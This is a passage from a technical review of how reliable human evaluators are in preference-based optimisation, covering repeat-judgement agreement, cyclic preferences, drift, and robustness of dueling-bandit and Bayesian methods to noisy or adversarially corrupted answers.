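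| The answers in a round do not affect which pairs the program shows in it | β does not have to grow with √Γ(T) |
| T is at least T₀ | After the first round only close rivals remain, so 6 can replace κ |

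## How people behave as evaluators

A simple way to test whether a person's preferences are fixed and their errors independent is to ask them the same question twice. If both assumptions hold, the chance of getting the same answer depends on how far apart the two options are in utility, not on how much time passes between the questions.

### The same person, asked twice

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared two chatbot replies to questions from their own ChatGPT history. The chatbot wrote one reply with access to facts about the person and the other without. Ten people came back three days later and judged the same pairs again, with their earlier answers hidden. They preferred the same reply in 51 of 75 cases, or 68%.

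Coin tosses would agree half the time, so 68% is lower than it sounds. If a person picks the better option with probability p on each occasion, independently, two answers agree with probability

$$p^2+(1-p)^2$$

Agreement of 68% then corresponds to p = 0.80. The table converts each p into a utility difference under the Bradley-Terry model, treating all pairs in a row as equally difficult.

| First answer | Same reply preferred again | Implied p | Implied difference in utility |
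|---|---|---|---|
| "Slightly better" | 17 of 29 (58.6%) | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| "Much better" | 34 of 46 (73.9%) | 0.85 | 1.70 |
| Both | 51 of 75 (68.0%) | 0.80 | 1.39 |

These figures are rough. Even if the 75 comparisons were independent, the 95% interval around 68% would run from about 57% to 79%, and the gap between "slightly" and "much" could be due to chance. People could also answer "about the same", which counted as a failure to repeat the preference. But the researchers had picked pairs whose replies differed substantially, so agreement on ordinary pairs may be lower.

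The calculation also treats every reversal as noise, although some of the ten people may have changed their minds in three days. Repeating the pairs after ten minutes too would help to separate the two. If agreement were also 68% after ten minutes, noise would be enough to explain the reversals. If it were 80% after ten minutes and 68% after three days, something would have changed in between. Reliably distinguishing 80% from 68% takes about 200 repeated pairs at each delay.

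*How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) proposes using repeated pairs to check whether paid annotators are making an effort, on the grounds that a committed annotator should rarely contradict themselves. The 68% figure makes this doubtful, since it comes from people judging answers to their own questions. Annotators can also contradict themselves because the pairs are difficult.

Numerical scores can vary even more. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi et al., 2026) searched PRISM, a dataset of scored chatbot conversations, for cases where someone had scored the same exchange more than once. It reports 44 cases with scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale, with an average gap of 35. One person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The 44 cases were selected for their large gaps, so they don't show how common such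 gaps are. Among all 683 pairs of identical or nearly identical exchanges, 20% had a gap of 15 points or more.

Ghafouri and colleagues classify 25 of the 44 cases as *non-attitudes*, answers from people who have no preference to report. It is plausible that people have no preference about a greeting, but scale drift would look the same in these data. Side-by-side choices would remove the problem of scale drift, but people without a preference would still not have one.

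Wording also affects scores. In PluriHarms, another dataset that Ghafouri and colleagues used, 100 people scored how harmful requests were, including three pairs with the same meaning but different wording. A person's two scores for a pair were within 15 points in 71% of cases and more than 30 points apart in 17%. One person gave 100 to a request for help in overriding a reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version.

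The less consistent half of the raters also gave harm scores that were 13 points lower on average. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency is not symmetric noise around a common value. This would matter for the convergence proofs, which assume that errors average to zero. However, the scale stops at 100, so a person who scores nearly everything above 90 cannot produce a gap of 15 points. Harsh raters will therefore look consistent even if they pay little attention, and the correlation alone is not enough to conclude that inattentive or undecided people lean towards leniency.

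People seem to choose more consistently when they can adjust something and feel the result. Ingraham, Remy and Rouse (2022), in *The role of user preference in the customized control of robotic exoskeletons*, studied 24 people walking with powered ankle exoskeletons. Half had no experience with the devices. Participants adjusted the strength and timing of the assistance over several trials, without seeing the numbers. Preferred strength ranged from 7.9 to 19.4 newton-metres. The standard deviation of one person's choices was typically 1.7 newton-metres, about 15% of that range. For timing, the standard deviation was 29% of the range, so people's preferences were less distinct in timing than in strength.

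These results don't translate directly into a rate of repeated choices. The walkers took 105 seconds on average to choose a setting and could try many alternatives first, whereas a comparison gives the program a single answer about two options.

### Agreement with other people

Much of the published work on annotators measures whether different people agree, rather than whether the same person would give the same label again. In *SocialArena* (2026), for example, three annotators each gave one of four possible labels to every item. All three agreed on 39% of items and exactly two agreed on 53%. On average, two annotators therefore agreed about 57% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing.

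*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) measured how consistently people rate the similarity of two model responses, both individually and compared with one another. People later rated some of the same pairs again with the order reversed, and the paper reports that each person's ratings were highly stable. Between people, Krippendorff's alpha (where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement) was only 0.373 for overall similarity and 0.606 for similarity of form. So people can disagree with one another while each applies a fairly stable standard.

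Disagreement between people with stable preferences is a problem for an optimiser only if it pools their answers. The pooled answers then depend on who is answering, even if each person's utility function is fixed. Exoskeleton researchers usually tune the device for one wearer at a time, and the evidence supports this. Tucker, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Human Preference-Based Learning for High-dimensional Optimization of Exoskeleton Walking Gaits*, found that utility functions differed between users. Schäfer, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *User preference-based human-in-the-loop tuning of exoskeleton assistance during walking*, had 11 people adjust a hip exoskeleton, and their preferred timings differed by up to 22.5% of a stride.

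### Close options and indifference

The Bradley-Terry model predicts more reversals when two options are close in utility. The chatbot repeats fit this prediction, and so does an exoskeleton experiment. In *Personalized Lower-limb Exoskeleton Assistance via Preference-based Bayesian Optimization*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) searched for each wearer's preferred setting, then compared it with random settings. Wearers chose the tuned setting less often when the random one produced a similar pattern of assistance. Physical similarity is only a proxy for closeness in utility, but the kernel methods also assume that the two are linked.

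People often have no preference. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, 148 of 821 judgements (18%) were "about the same". Most preferential Bayesian optimisation methods force the evaluator to choose, which makes these judgements close to random. Erarslan and colleagues add a third answer, "indifferent", to their noisy-utility model. The evaluator gives this answer if the perceived difference in utility is smaller than a threshold γ, the *just-noticeable difference*.

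Suppose the noise in the difference has a standard deviation of 1 and γ is 0.5. The evaluator then answers "indifferent" 38% of the time when the options are equally good, 24% when their utilities differ by 1, and 6% when they differ by 2. An "indifferent" answer is therefore evidence that two options are close in utility. In simulations by Erarslan and colleagues, their method clearly outperformed competing methods once 10–20% of answers were "indifferent". The share of ties in the chatbot judgements falls within that range.

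Liu and colleagues recorded indifference as two votes, one for each setting. They say that this reduces uncertainty and leaves the average estimate unchanged, but the average estimate stays the same only if the model's estimates for the two settings were already equal. One win and one loss are most likely when the difference in utility is zero, so if the model had estimated one setting's utility as 2 higher than the other's, the two votes would pull the estimates together. An experimenter would probably want this change.

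### Are people's preferences cyclic?

The best-known evidence for cyclic preferences comes from Amos Tversky's *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969). He showed people pairs from a set of five gambles, which ranged from a 7 in 24 chance of winning $5.00 to an 11 in 24 chance of winning $4.00. Each step along the range raised the chance of winning by 1 in 24 and lowered the prize by 25 cents. The chance appeared as a shaded sector of a disc, so neighbouring gambles looked almost equally likely to pay out.

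Tversky expected people to ignore the small difference in the chance of winning between neighbouring gambles and take the larger prize. He expected them to take the safer gamble when comparing the two ends of the list, because the difference in chance would be too obvious to ignore, and these choices together would form a cycle. He gave 18 students a preliminary test, selected eight who showed some sign of this pattern, had each of them judge every pair 20 times, and reported reliable cycles.

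Cyclic preferences are hard to test for because weak preferences can produce cycles by chance. Suppose a person is indifferent between Tversky's five gambles and answers at random. If we take the majority answer for each pair and ignore ties, only 120 of the 1,024 possible patterns form a consistent ranking, so this person would appear to have cyclic preferences 88% of the time. Iverson and Falmagne reanalysed Tversky's data in *Statistical Issues in Measurement* (1985) with a test that allowed for this, and found a significant violation of transitivity in only one of the eight students.

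Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober raised a further objection in *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011). A person may have a consistent ranking at every moment but not always the same one. If so, the choice probabilities for any three options must satisfy

$$P(a\succ b)+P(b\succ c)-P(a\succ c)\le 1$$

Suppose someone looking at the warm, neutral and cool photographs uses each of three rankings a third of the time: warm–neutral–cool, neutral–cool–warm and cool–warm–neutral. This person picks warm over neutral, neutral over cool and cool over warm, each with probability 67%, even though none of the rankings is cyclic. Regenwetter and colleagues reconsidered Tversky's data and more than 20 other studies, and concluded that many of the results were compatible with consistent rankings.

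This defence does little to help an optimiser, because the person who switches between three rankings still has no Condorcet winner, and no fixed utility function produces those probabilities. The convergence proofs depend on the probabilities, not on whether the person's preferences are really cyclic, though that question matters to a theory of rationality.

The defence also assumes that each answer is an independent draw from the person's set of rankings. Michael Birnbaum tested this in *A Statistical Test of Independence in Choice Data with Small Samples* (2012), using data from an experiment by Regenwetter and colleagues with 18 people. One of his two tests checked whether people's answers matched better between repetitions close together in time than between those further apart. Eight of the 18 failed at least one test, far more than chance would produce. Some of them apparently changed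 their preferences during the experiment, so part of what looks like inconsistency may be drift.

Cycles can also appear in pooled answers. For *Automatic design optimization of preference-based subjective evaluation with online learning*, Yasuda and Toda (2024) recruited 321 crowdsourced listeners and asked which of two singing clips sounded more natural. The clips came from 27 sources, including natural recordings of two groups of singers. In the final results, the first group beat the second 52% of the time, the second beat a synthetic voice 54% of the time, and the synthetic voice beat the first group 54% of the time. Each figure comes from roughly 480 answers, for which 52% is well within the noise around 50%, so this cycle could easily be an accident, as with most of Tversky's students.

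### Changes during a session

Learning is the best-documented change in the exoskeleton work. In Ingraham and colleagues' experiment, people new to exoskeletons preferred stronger assistance as the trials went on, and experienced users preferred stronger assistance than the newcomers. The newcomers' preferences drifted upward during the experiment, so some of their variation between trials came from this trend rather than from noise. *Exoskeletons with personalize-your-own settings* (2022), a University of Michigan news release about the work, suggests using such findings to decide how often to retune a device.

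Fatigue is harder to measure because experimenters try to prevent it. Liu and colleagues gave walkers a five-minute break after every 15 minutes and kept the total under two hours a day, which was sensible for the participants but left the effect of fatigue unmeasured. *Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation* (2025) took a more informative approach, tracking the time and quality of people's judgements over long sessions and having them repeat 10% of the items after a week. But only five people used each answer format, so the results give only a rough estimate for annotators in general.

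Earlier items can also influence later choices, as Simonson and Tversky showed for consumer products in *Choice in Context* (1992). People who had first seen options where extra quality was expensive were more willing to pay for quality in a later choice, because it now looked like a bargain. Showing options side by side doesn't prevent this effect, because the earlier options change how much people value one feature relative to another.

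A search may be especially prone to such effects because its early questions determine what a person has seen. In Schäfer and colleagues' experiment, everyone started from the same setting, and 97.5% of adjustments changed only one control. Each person explored only about half the range the group covered. Everyone tuned the device only once, so the experiment does not show whether they would have reached the same setting from a different starting point. Moving the timing by up to 8% of a stride did not significantly change the energy they used, so effort alone gave them little reason to move away from a setting near the start.

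People may also discover what they want by looking at the options. Shankar and colleagues call this *criteria drift* in *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), a qualitative study of nine practitioners grading language model outputs. The practitioners needed criteria to grade the outputs, but grading led them to add criteria and reinterpret existing ones. Nine interviews cannot show how often this happens or how many grades it would reverse. If it is common, an evaluator's first answers will be the least reliable guide to their final preferences, even when they are alert and careful throughout.

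### Changes over months

Noise and drift should be distinguishable over longer periods. If preferences drift steadily, answers given four years apart should agree less than answers given two years apart, whereas the length of the delay should make no difference if people are merely noisy.

*The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (Converse, 1964) used interviews that asked the same Americans about politics in 1956, 1958 and 1960. A person's answers often agreed poorly from one interview to the next. On the issue Converse examined most closely, the role of government in housing and electric power, answers four years apart matched about as well as answers two years apart. He inferred that a minority held firm opinions and the rest answered more or less at random. Changes in a person's answers over several years therefore do not by themselves show that their preferences have changed.

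In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026), one expert reader divided three Sumerian myths into segments and labelled the function of each, then repeated the task months later. The boundaries stayed in much the same places, but the labels changed in every myth. The changes were systematic. Much the same functions appeared, but they started one step earlier or later, a pattern that random noise would not usually produce. However, this was one person interpreting texts, and a change in interpretation does not necessarily mean a change in preference.

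Physical adaptation is another reason to expect slow drift. Schäfer and colleagues cite an experiment in which people needed about 109 minutes of exoskeleton walking, spread over several days, before further training stopped reducing their energy use. Someone who chooses a setting in the first 20 minutes is still learning to use the device. The experiment measured energy use, so it does not show how much the preferred setting would change.

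This kind of evidence is far from sufficient for optimisation. To measure drift directly, researchers would ask the same people to compare the same pairs after minutes, weeks and months, and check whether agreement with their earlier choices falls as the delay grows. Studies of drift in language-model training have mostly used simulated changes instead.

### Evidence from real searches

Most of the evidence above comes from fixed sets of questions or from people adjusting a device themselves. Liu and colleagues instead ran real searches with five people already familiar with the exoskeleton. Each search tuned six settings in 20 comparisons at a fixed walking speed. In validation afterwards, the walkers picked the tuned setting over a random one 90.7% of the time. *User preference optimization for control of ankle exoskeletons* (2023) reports a similar figure, 88%, from 13 people who each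 completed three searches of fewer than 50 questions.

These results are encouraging for such short searches, and they show that human answers contain enough information to find settings better than random ones. But random settings are easy to beat. If the best setting has a utility 3 higher than a typical random one, it wins 95% of the time, and a setting 0.75 below the best still wins 90% of the time. The validation therefore does not show whether a search converged or stopped some way short.

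Liu and colleagues also observed that the proposed settings changed little in the later rounds, and took this as a sign of convergence. However, their program drew 90% of its candidates from a distribution centred on settings it already rated highly, so the proposals would tend to settle even if the walker's preferences were still changing.

Yasuda and Toda's singing test was much larger, with 24,960 comparisons. Their program sorted the 27 sources from best to worst, stopping early on a pair when one source was clearly ahead and collecting more answers on close pairs. They assumed preferences were transitive, which let the program skip 268 of the 351 possible pairs. It had a complete ranking after 15,248 comparisons and used the rest to recheck the pairs behind that ranking.

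In one of those rechecks, the program declared one source the loser to another after 18 answers, when it had won only 6% of their comparisons. After 331 answers, it had won 54%. Yasuda and Toda attribute the reversal to the 5% error rate they allowed. But if the source had an independent 54% chance of winning each comparison, it would win at most one of the first 18 only about once in 50,000 times. Even allowing for the program's repeated checks and the 83 pairs it compared, chance is an unlikely explanation. A few listeners may have supplied many of the early answers, or the first clips may have been unrepresentative. Either would violate the stopping rule's assumption that answers are independent draws with one fixed probability.

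Listeners had previously rated the singing test's 27 sources for naturalness on a five-point scale. The ratings and the singing test both found a statistically significant difference for 47 pairs, but they disagreed about which source was better in nine of them. This shows that a program can converge on a different winner depending on how it collects judgements, though not that individuals contradicted themselves, because the groups of listeners differed. Ou and colleagues' comparison of six answer interfaces is therefore relevant to the repairs.

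Neither Liu and colleagues nor Yasuda and Toda had people repeat their early comparisons at the end of the run, so their data can't be used to measure how much any one person's preferences moved during a search. Adding a few repeats would take little effort, but one person's session is too short for a precise estimate. Even if 10 of 20 comparisons were repeats, the margin of error on that person's rate of agreement would be about 25 percentage points.

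## Errors in single answers

Suppose an evaluator has stable, consistent preferences but sometimes gives a wrong answer. The harm to the search depends on both how many errors there are and which comparisons they affect. Errors that are equally likely on every pair slow the search, but a few errors on certain pairs can make it settle on the wrong option.

### Majority votes and random flips

The simplest remedy for noise is to repeat a question and go with the majority. Suppose someone who prefers A to B picks A with probability p, which is more than 1/2, and each answer is independent. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average strays from its expected value, limits the chance that A fails to win a majority of n answers:

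$$P(\text{A fails to win a majority}) \;\le\; e^{-2n(p-1/2)^2}$$

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 and solving for n gives

$$n=\frac{\log 20}{2\,(p-1/2)^2}\approx\frac{1.5}{(p-1/2)^2}$$

Hoeffding's inequality guarantees 95% confidence after 24 comparisons if A wins 75% of the time. If A wins 55% of the time, about 600 are needed, because the gap p − 1/2 is a fifth as large and the number needed grows with its inverse square. These bounds are conservative, and an exact binomial calculation gives 9 and about 270. But even 9 repeats would use up almost half of a 20-comparison exoskeleton search, which is why optimisers tend to pool answers about similar pairs.

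Now suppose the person also hits the wrong button with probability η, whatever the pair. A wins with probability (1 − η)p + η(1 − p), so the gap becomes

$$(1-2\eta)\left(p-\tfrac12\right)$$

and the number of comparisons grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2η)².

| Flip rate η | Cost multiplier | Comparisons if A wins 75% | Comparisons if A wins 55% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 24 | 600 |
| 5% | 1.2 | 30 | 740 |
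| 10% | 1.6 | 38 | 937 |
| 20% | 2.8 | 67 | 1,665 |
| 40% | 25 | 600 | 14,979 |

An evaluator who clicks at random 40% of the time has a flip rate η of 20%, since half of the random clicks are right. As long as η is below one half, the better option wins most of the time and the Condorcet winner stays the same. A dueling bandit that only counts wins will still find it, but more slowly.

This holds only if the flips favour neither option. Suppose a person clicks the left-hand picture without looking 20% of the time, and the app always puts its current favourite on the left. A challenger that would win 60% of careful comparisons wins only 48%, so the favourite keeps its place however long the search runs. If the app placed the pictures at random, the challenger would win 58%.

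### When the link function is wrong

Preferential Bayesian optimisation is more sensitive to a wrong link function than counting wins is, because it uses that function to convert an option's margin of victory into an estimate of how much better the option is.

Suppose a person's utilities for cold, cool, neutral and warm versions of a photograph are 0, 2, 4 and 5, and they press the wrong button 5% of the time. The app fits a Bradley-Terry model that does not account for these mistakes. For simplicity, this example omits the kernel and the regulariser, and assumes the app has asked about only three pairs, many times each.

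| Pair | True difference | Wins without slips | Wins with slips | Difference the app infers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm against cold | 5 | 99.3% | 94.4% | 2.82 |
| Neutral against cool | 2 | 88.1% | 84.3% | 1.68 |
| Cool against cold | 2 | 88.1% | 84.3% | 1.68 |

The app adds up the last two rows and places neutral 3.36 above cold, but it places warm only 2.82 above cold. It therefore ranks neutral above warm and predicts that warm would beat neutral 37% of the time. The true figure, including slips, is 71%. Further answers to the same three questions shrink the app's margin of error without correcting the ranking. If the app deletes options permanently, it will delete warm once that margin falls below 13 percentage points.

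Comparing warm and neutral directly would reveal the mistake. MR-LPF would probably make that comparison here, because it selects the most uncertain pair. With thousands of options, however, any program has to infer the preference between most pairs from answers about other pairs.

The distortion is worst for easy pairs because logistic regression gives more weight to answers that are unlikely under the fitted model. If the fitted difference is 5, an answer that contradicts it pulls the estimate down about 148 times as hard as an agreeing answer pulls it up. At a difference of 1, the ratio is only 2.7. *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (2025), a paper on language-model training, calls a loss function robust if the influence of a flipped answer shrinks to zero as the model's probability for that answer approaches zero. However, such a loss also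 discounts correct answers when a mistaken model gives them a low probability.

Confidence intervals also fail. The learner in *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits* keeps every utility function whose total log loss is within a radius of the best fit's. For a finite list of candidates, this radius is of order log(number of candidates/δ), or about 10 for 1,000 candidates and 95% confidence (δ = 0.05). If the app in the example asks its three questions equally often, the true utilities' log loss exceeds the best fit's by an average of 0.028 per answer. After about 360 answers, the expected excess passes 10, and the learner tends to exclude the true function from a set that should contain it 95% of the time.

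The choice of questions matters as much as the link. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) describes how Bradley-Terry scores can still be interpreted when the model is wrong. They are the scores whose differences are closest, in the least-squares sense, to the log-odds of each pair's winning rates. For all six pairs of photographs, this gives scores of 3.29, 2.65, 1.22 and 0. The differences are too small, but the order is right. The order will always be right if every pair counts equally and winning rates rise with the difference in utility. The earlier ranking was wrong because the app had asked about only some pairs, as an optimiser must do to save questions.

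Some wrong link functions do little harm in simulations. *Score-Based Density Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) used comparisons to estimate whole distributions rather than find a best option. Its method assumed Bradley-Terry noise at a fixed level, and the results were fairly robust when the simulated evaluator had a different type or level of noise. Erarslan and colleagues varied the noise level that their optimiser assumed from a quarter to four times the default, and found similar performance on all seven test functions. But errors on very easy pairs remain rare when the noise level changes, and also under the exponential noise that the density study tried, so neither study tests an evaluator who makes mistakes on easy and hard pairs alike.

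Evidence from real crowds is less reassuring. *Robust Subjective Visual Property Prediction from Crowdsourced Pairwise Labels* (2015) tried to predict properties such as how interesting a video is. A plain Bradley-Terry-Luce fit performed much worse than the paper's own method, and the paper attributes the gap to the plain fit having no step for removing outliers. Standard statistical criteria for choosing between models flagged no outliers.

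If the slip rate η is known and constant, the program can use η + (1 − 2η)μ(z) as its link function. In the photograph example, this would recover the true utilities.

### Noise that varies across options

People find some options harder to judge than others. Sinaga, Martinelli and colleagues (2024), in *Heteroscedastic Preferential Bayesian Optimization with Informative Noise Distributions*, give the example of a chemist who can easily compare glucose-related molecules but struggles with alcohol-related ones. They let the noise variance s²(x) depend on the option:

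$$P(x\succ x')=\Phi\!\left(\frac{f(x)-f(x')}{\sqrt{s^2(x)+s^2(x')}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The better option still wins more than half of the time, but the margin no longer depends on utility alone. Suppose molecule A has a utility of 3 and a noise variance of 8, molecule B has a utility of 2 and no noise, and a reference molecule has a utility of 0 and a variance of 1. A beats the reference 84% of the time and B beats it 98% of the time. A program that assumes equal noise and has only these results will rank B first, although A would beat B 64% of the time in a direct comparison.

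To estimate the noise, Sinaga and colleagues ask the user to name some *anchors* before the search begins. These are options that the user can judge reliably. The model assigns little noise to options near the anchors and more to those further away. When the program selects its next question, it subtracts a penalty for noise from the usual score.

The tests used synthetic functions, with 30 runs each. On a curve with two similar peaks, one near the anchors, programs with and without the penalty found the best value about equally quickly, but those with the penalty had lower cumulative regret. In a four-dimensional problem, the programs with the penalty still found competitive values even though the region of reliable judgement was far from the best point.

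However, the main measure of success in these tests is utility minus a multiple of the noise variance, which favours any method that avoids noisy options. This penalty makes sense for choosing questions but not for evaluating the final recommendation, because being hard for a chemist to judge does not make a molecule a worse drug.

The number of anchors is another limitation. Sinaga and colleagues prove a bound on the squared error of the estimated variance. According to this bound, if the noise pattern has a smoothness of 2 (roughly, it is twice differentiable), halving the error takes about 2.4 times as many anchors with one input and 11 times as many with ten.

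### Answers of "no difference"

In Erarslan and colleagues' threshold model, forcing people to choose can increase the number of questions needed. Suppose one option is better by 0.2, with the same noise of 1 and threshold of 0.5 as before. The person prefers the better option 38% of the time, prefers the other 24% of the time and sees no difference 38% of the time. If they have to choose and toss a coin when they see no difference, they choose the better option in 57% of comparisons, and by Hoeffding's inequality a reliable verdict takes about 306 questions. If the app accepts "no difference" and counts only decisive answers, 61% of those favour the better option, and about 190 questions are enough.

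Erarslan and colleagues also use the threshold to choose questions. Their program selects the option whose comparison with the previous one should reveal most about the highest achievable utility. It favours comparisons where the expected difference is close to the threshold, because the person will probably see no difference if it is far below, and the answer is obvious if it is far above.

Learning the threshold instead of fixing it at zero reduced the program's final regret on all seven test functions, for example from 0.031 to 0.020 on one smooth function and from 0.163 to 0.093 on one with many local peaks. A three-answer model with a standard selection rule had a regret of 0.039 or more on the smooth function, so better choice of questions accounted for much of the program's benefit. But the simulated evaluators followed the same three-answer model as the program. When they always had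 a definite preference, an existing two-answer method had lower regret.

Erarslan and colleagues also ran a trial with three operators of a food extruder, a machine that turns plant-based ingredients into a meat substitute. Operators had to judge each sample while it was warm, so they could compare it only with the previous one. Over 30 rounds, each operator reported no difference two to four times, which is around the 10% at which the three-answer model began to help in the simulations. All three were satisfied with the final setting, and none found one they preferred in one to four further attempts by hand. The trial did not test another method, so it shows that the procedure is practical but not that it is better than an alternative.

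An answer of "no difference" can also be misleading. Erarslan and colleagues observe that operators often cannot choose because two samples are poor in different ways, yet their model would treat this as evidence that the utilities are close. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) adds a fourth answer, "incomparable", and proves that its model becomes the Bradley-Terry model when neither "no difference" nor "incomparable" can occur. Its guarantee on estimation error requires independent pairs from a fixed distribution, which no longer holds once an optimiser uses earlier answers to pick its next question.

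### Very unequal options

Pairs can also be too easy. When one option is much better than the other, the answer gives little information about the size of the difference. This problem, called *saturation*, is why κ can be so large in the kernel bounds. MR-LPF avoids it by deleting weak options. *Saturation-Insensitive Dueling Bandits with General Function Approximation* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) avoids it through the choice of opponent, and its analysis covers a much wider range of utility functions than the kernel methods do.

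Their algorithm, SI-CDB, fits a utility function r₁ to the answers so far and shows the option a that r₁ rates highest. It then searches over every opponent b and every utility function r that is still plausible, and chooses the combination that maximises

$$r_1(b)+2\Big[\big(r_1(a)-r_1(b)\big)-\big(r(a)-r(b)\big)\Big]$$

The term r₁(b) favours opponents with high fitted values, and the bracket favours those that may be closer to a than estimated. Zhang and colleagues prove that the combined shortfall of a and b is then at most a small multiple of the errors in the estimated difference between them. Once these errors are small, both options must be close to the best and therefore to each other, where the sigmoid is steep and answers are informative.

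The argument depends on both options in a pair being good, not just the favourite. A program that kept pairing the best option with a very poor one would have the right favourite but learn little from each answer. Avoiding lopsided pairs also limits the damage from slips, which distort the fit most when the choice is easy.

For utilities that are a weighted sum of d known features and lie between −B and B, Zhang and colleagues prove a regret bound of order

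$$d\sqrt{BT}+\frac{d^2B^2}{\dot\mu(2B)^2}$$

The slope of the sigmoid no longer affects the term that grows with T, but it makes the second term very large. With ten features and B = 5, the second term is about 10^12, and the first term exceeds it only after about 3 × 10^21 comparisons, ignoring constants and logarithms. With B = 1, this happens after about 820,000 comparisons. SI-CDB also requires a lot of computation, because every round involves an exact search over all plausible utility functions.

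### A budget for arbitrary errors

Random slips, uneven noise and indifference all follow some probability law. A more cautious approach is to assume no law and only limit the number of arbitrarily wrong answers to a *corruption budget* C. In *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback*, Di, He and Gu (2024) imagine an adversary who sees each pair and the person's true answer, and can flip at most C answers in T rounds. Ordinary Bradley-Terry noise does not count towards the budget.

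In their setting, each option has d known features and its utility is a weighted sum of them, with unknown weights θ. The available options and their features can change from round to round, as when the app moves on to a new photograph. The learner estimates θ by solving

$$\lambda\theta+\sum_i w_i\big[\mu(\phi_i^{\top}\theta)-o_i\big]\phi_i=0,\qquad w_i=\min\left(1,\frac{\alpha}{u_i}\right)$$

Here φᵢ is the difference between the features of the two options, and oᵢ is the answer the learner received, which may have been flipped. The number uᵢ is the model's uncertainty about the pair before the answer arrives, and α sets the uncertainty above which answers lose weight. With α = 0.2, an answer gets full weight if uᵢ = 0.1 and a weight of 0.2 if uᵢ = 1.

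An answer about an unfamiliar kind of pair can move the estimate a long way, so the adversary would do most damage there. The weights cap the influence of each answer at α, and C flips together add at most αC to the confidence radius:

$$\beta=\sqrt{\lambda}\,B+\alpha C+\sqrt{\frac{d\log\big((1+2T/\lambda)/\delta\big)}{\kappa}}$$

In this formula κ is the smallest slope of the link function, the inverse of the κ in the kernel bounds. Di and colleagues set α to √d/(C√κ), which makes αC equal to √(d/κ). The corruption term is then no larger than the random-error term in order of magnitude, and β barely depends on C. The price is that the learner gains less from answers with reduced weight. Rounds with full weight contribute regret of order d√T/κ and the others contribute dC/κ, so the total, ignoring logarithms, is of order

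$$\frac{d\sqrt{T}+dC}{\kappa}$$

The weights depend on the pair, not on the answer. The method limits how much any answer can matter, without identifying which answers are false.

Di and colleagues also prove a lower bound of the same order. Every algorithm has regret of at least order (d√T + dC)/κ on some problem whose link function has minimum slope κ. Informally, the factor d in dC arises because the best option could lie in any of d directions, and the adversary can make each one look worthless for its first C tests. The learner therefore needs about C tests in every direction to be sure, and most of them are wasted.

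Now suppose that 5% of answers are corrupted, so C = 0.05T. The table uses ten features and leaves out κ, constants and logarithms.

| Comparisons T | Flipped answers C | d√T | dC | Bound per comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 100 | 50 | 1.50 |
| 10,000 | 500 | 1,000 | 5,000 | 0.60 |
| 1,000,000 | 50,000 | 10,000 | 500,000 | 0.51 |

The bound per comparison levels off at 0.5, so the guarantee is now linear in T, and by the lower bound no other algorithm can do better in the worst case. With B = 1 and the sigmoid link, κ is about 0.105, and including it raises the limit from 0.5 to about 4.8. Di and colleagues add the shortfalls of the two options, so regret per round can never exceed 4 and a limit of 4.8 guarantees nothing.

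Corruption adds little to the regret bound only while C is no larger than about √T, which is 100 answers out of 10,000, or 1%. In practice nobody knows C, so the learner has to set a tolerance in advance. If the true number of flips stays below the tolerance, the bound holds with the tolerance in place of C. If it exceeds the tolerance, the only remaining bound is of order T. But a high tolerance loosens the bound even when few answers are flipped. He et al. (2022) proved, for linear bandits with numerical rewards, that no algorithm can have nearly optimal regret on clean data and still guarantee sublinear regret once corruption well exceeds √T.

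Di and colleagues give a second algorithm, for the sigmoid, that removes κ from the term that grows with √T. The corruption term still contains κ because the adversary can wait for a very unequal pair, where the slope is tiny, and flip that answer, which is the deliberate equivalent of a slip on an easy pair.

Regret also depends on what the adversary knows. For K separate options, *Versatile Dueling Bandits* gives a bound that adds C to the regret without multiplying it by K, but it assumes the adversary acts before seeing which pair the learner will choose.

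### Late answers

Some answers arrive only after the program has asked several more questions, as when a customer reviews a meal days later. *Robust Linear Dueling Bandits with Post-serving Context under Unknown Delays* (Oh, 2026) considers such delays together with corrupted answers. Its algorithm also predicts features that can be observed only after it has made its choice, such as the temperature of the food on delivery.

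Delays can make corruption more harmful, because each false answer has more influence when few answers have arrived. In a standard analysis, the regret bound contains the product of C and a measure of delay. Oh avoids this by calculating each weight when the program asks the question, from all the pairs shown so far, including those still awaiting an answer. The bound is then of order

$$d\big(\sqrt{T}+C+D\big)$$

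where D is the average delay if delays are random, or the square root of the total delay if an adversary sets them. (The bound treats κ as a constant and assumes that the late features are easy to predict.) In Oh's main experiments, C was 25 and D was 100. Their sum is 125, whereas their product would be 2,500. Oh's lower bound, which leaves out the late features, matches this rate for random delays and is within a factor of √d of it for adversarial ones.

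The algorithm uses the same cap on influence as Di and colleagues' algorithm, with C + D in place of C. It requires an estimate of the total budget but no information about whether delays are random or adversarial.

### Is an adversary a fair model of a person?

The adversarial model is far too pessimistic for careless mistakes. If a person flips 5% of their answers at random, a majority vote needs only 1.2 times as many comparisons, but the worst-case regret grows linearly if an adversary chooses which 5% to flip. The adversary knows the true answers and flips those that do the most harm. People don't choose their mistakes this way, and they reverse themselves most often on close pairs. The Bradley-Terry model already allows for most of those reversals, so they should not count towards C.

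The corruption-budget model suits occasional faults that follow no particular pattern, such as those of a person who stops paying attention for ten questions or of a few careless crowd workers. The early result that later reversed in Yasuda and Toda's singing test may be an example, since a few listeners who gave only a tiny share of all the answers could have caused it. Unlike a model of independent flips, a corruption budget covers such a cluster of errors without requiring anyone to describe it.

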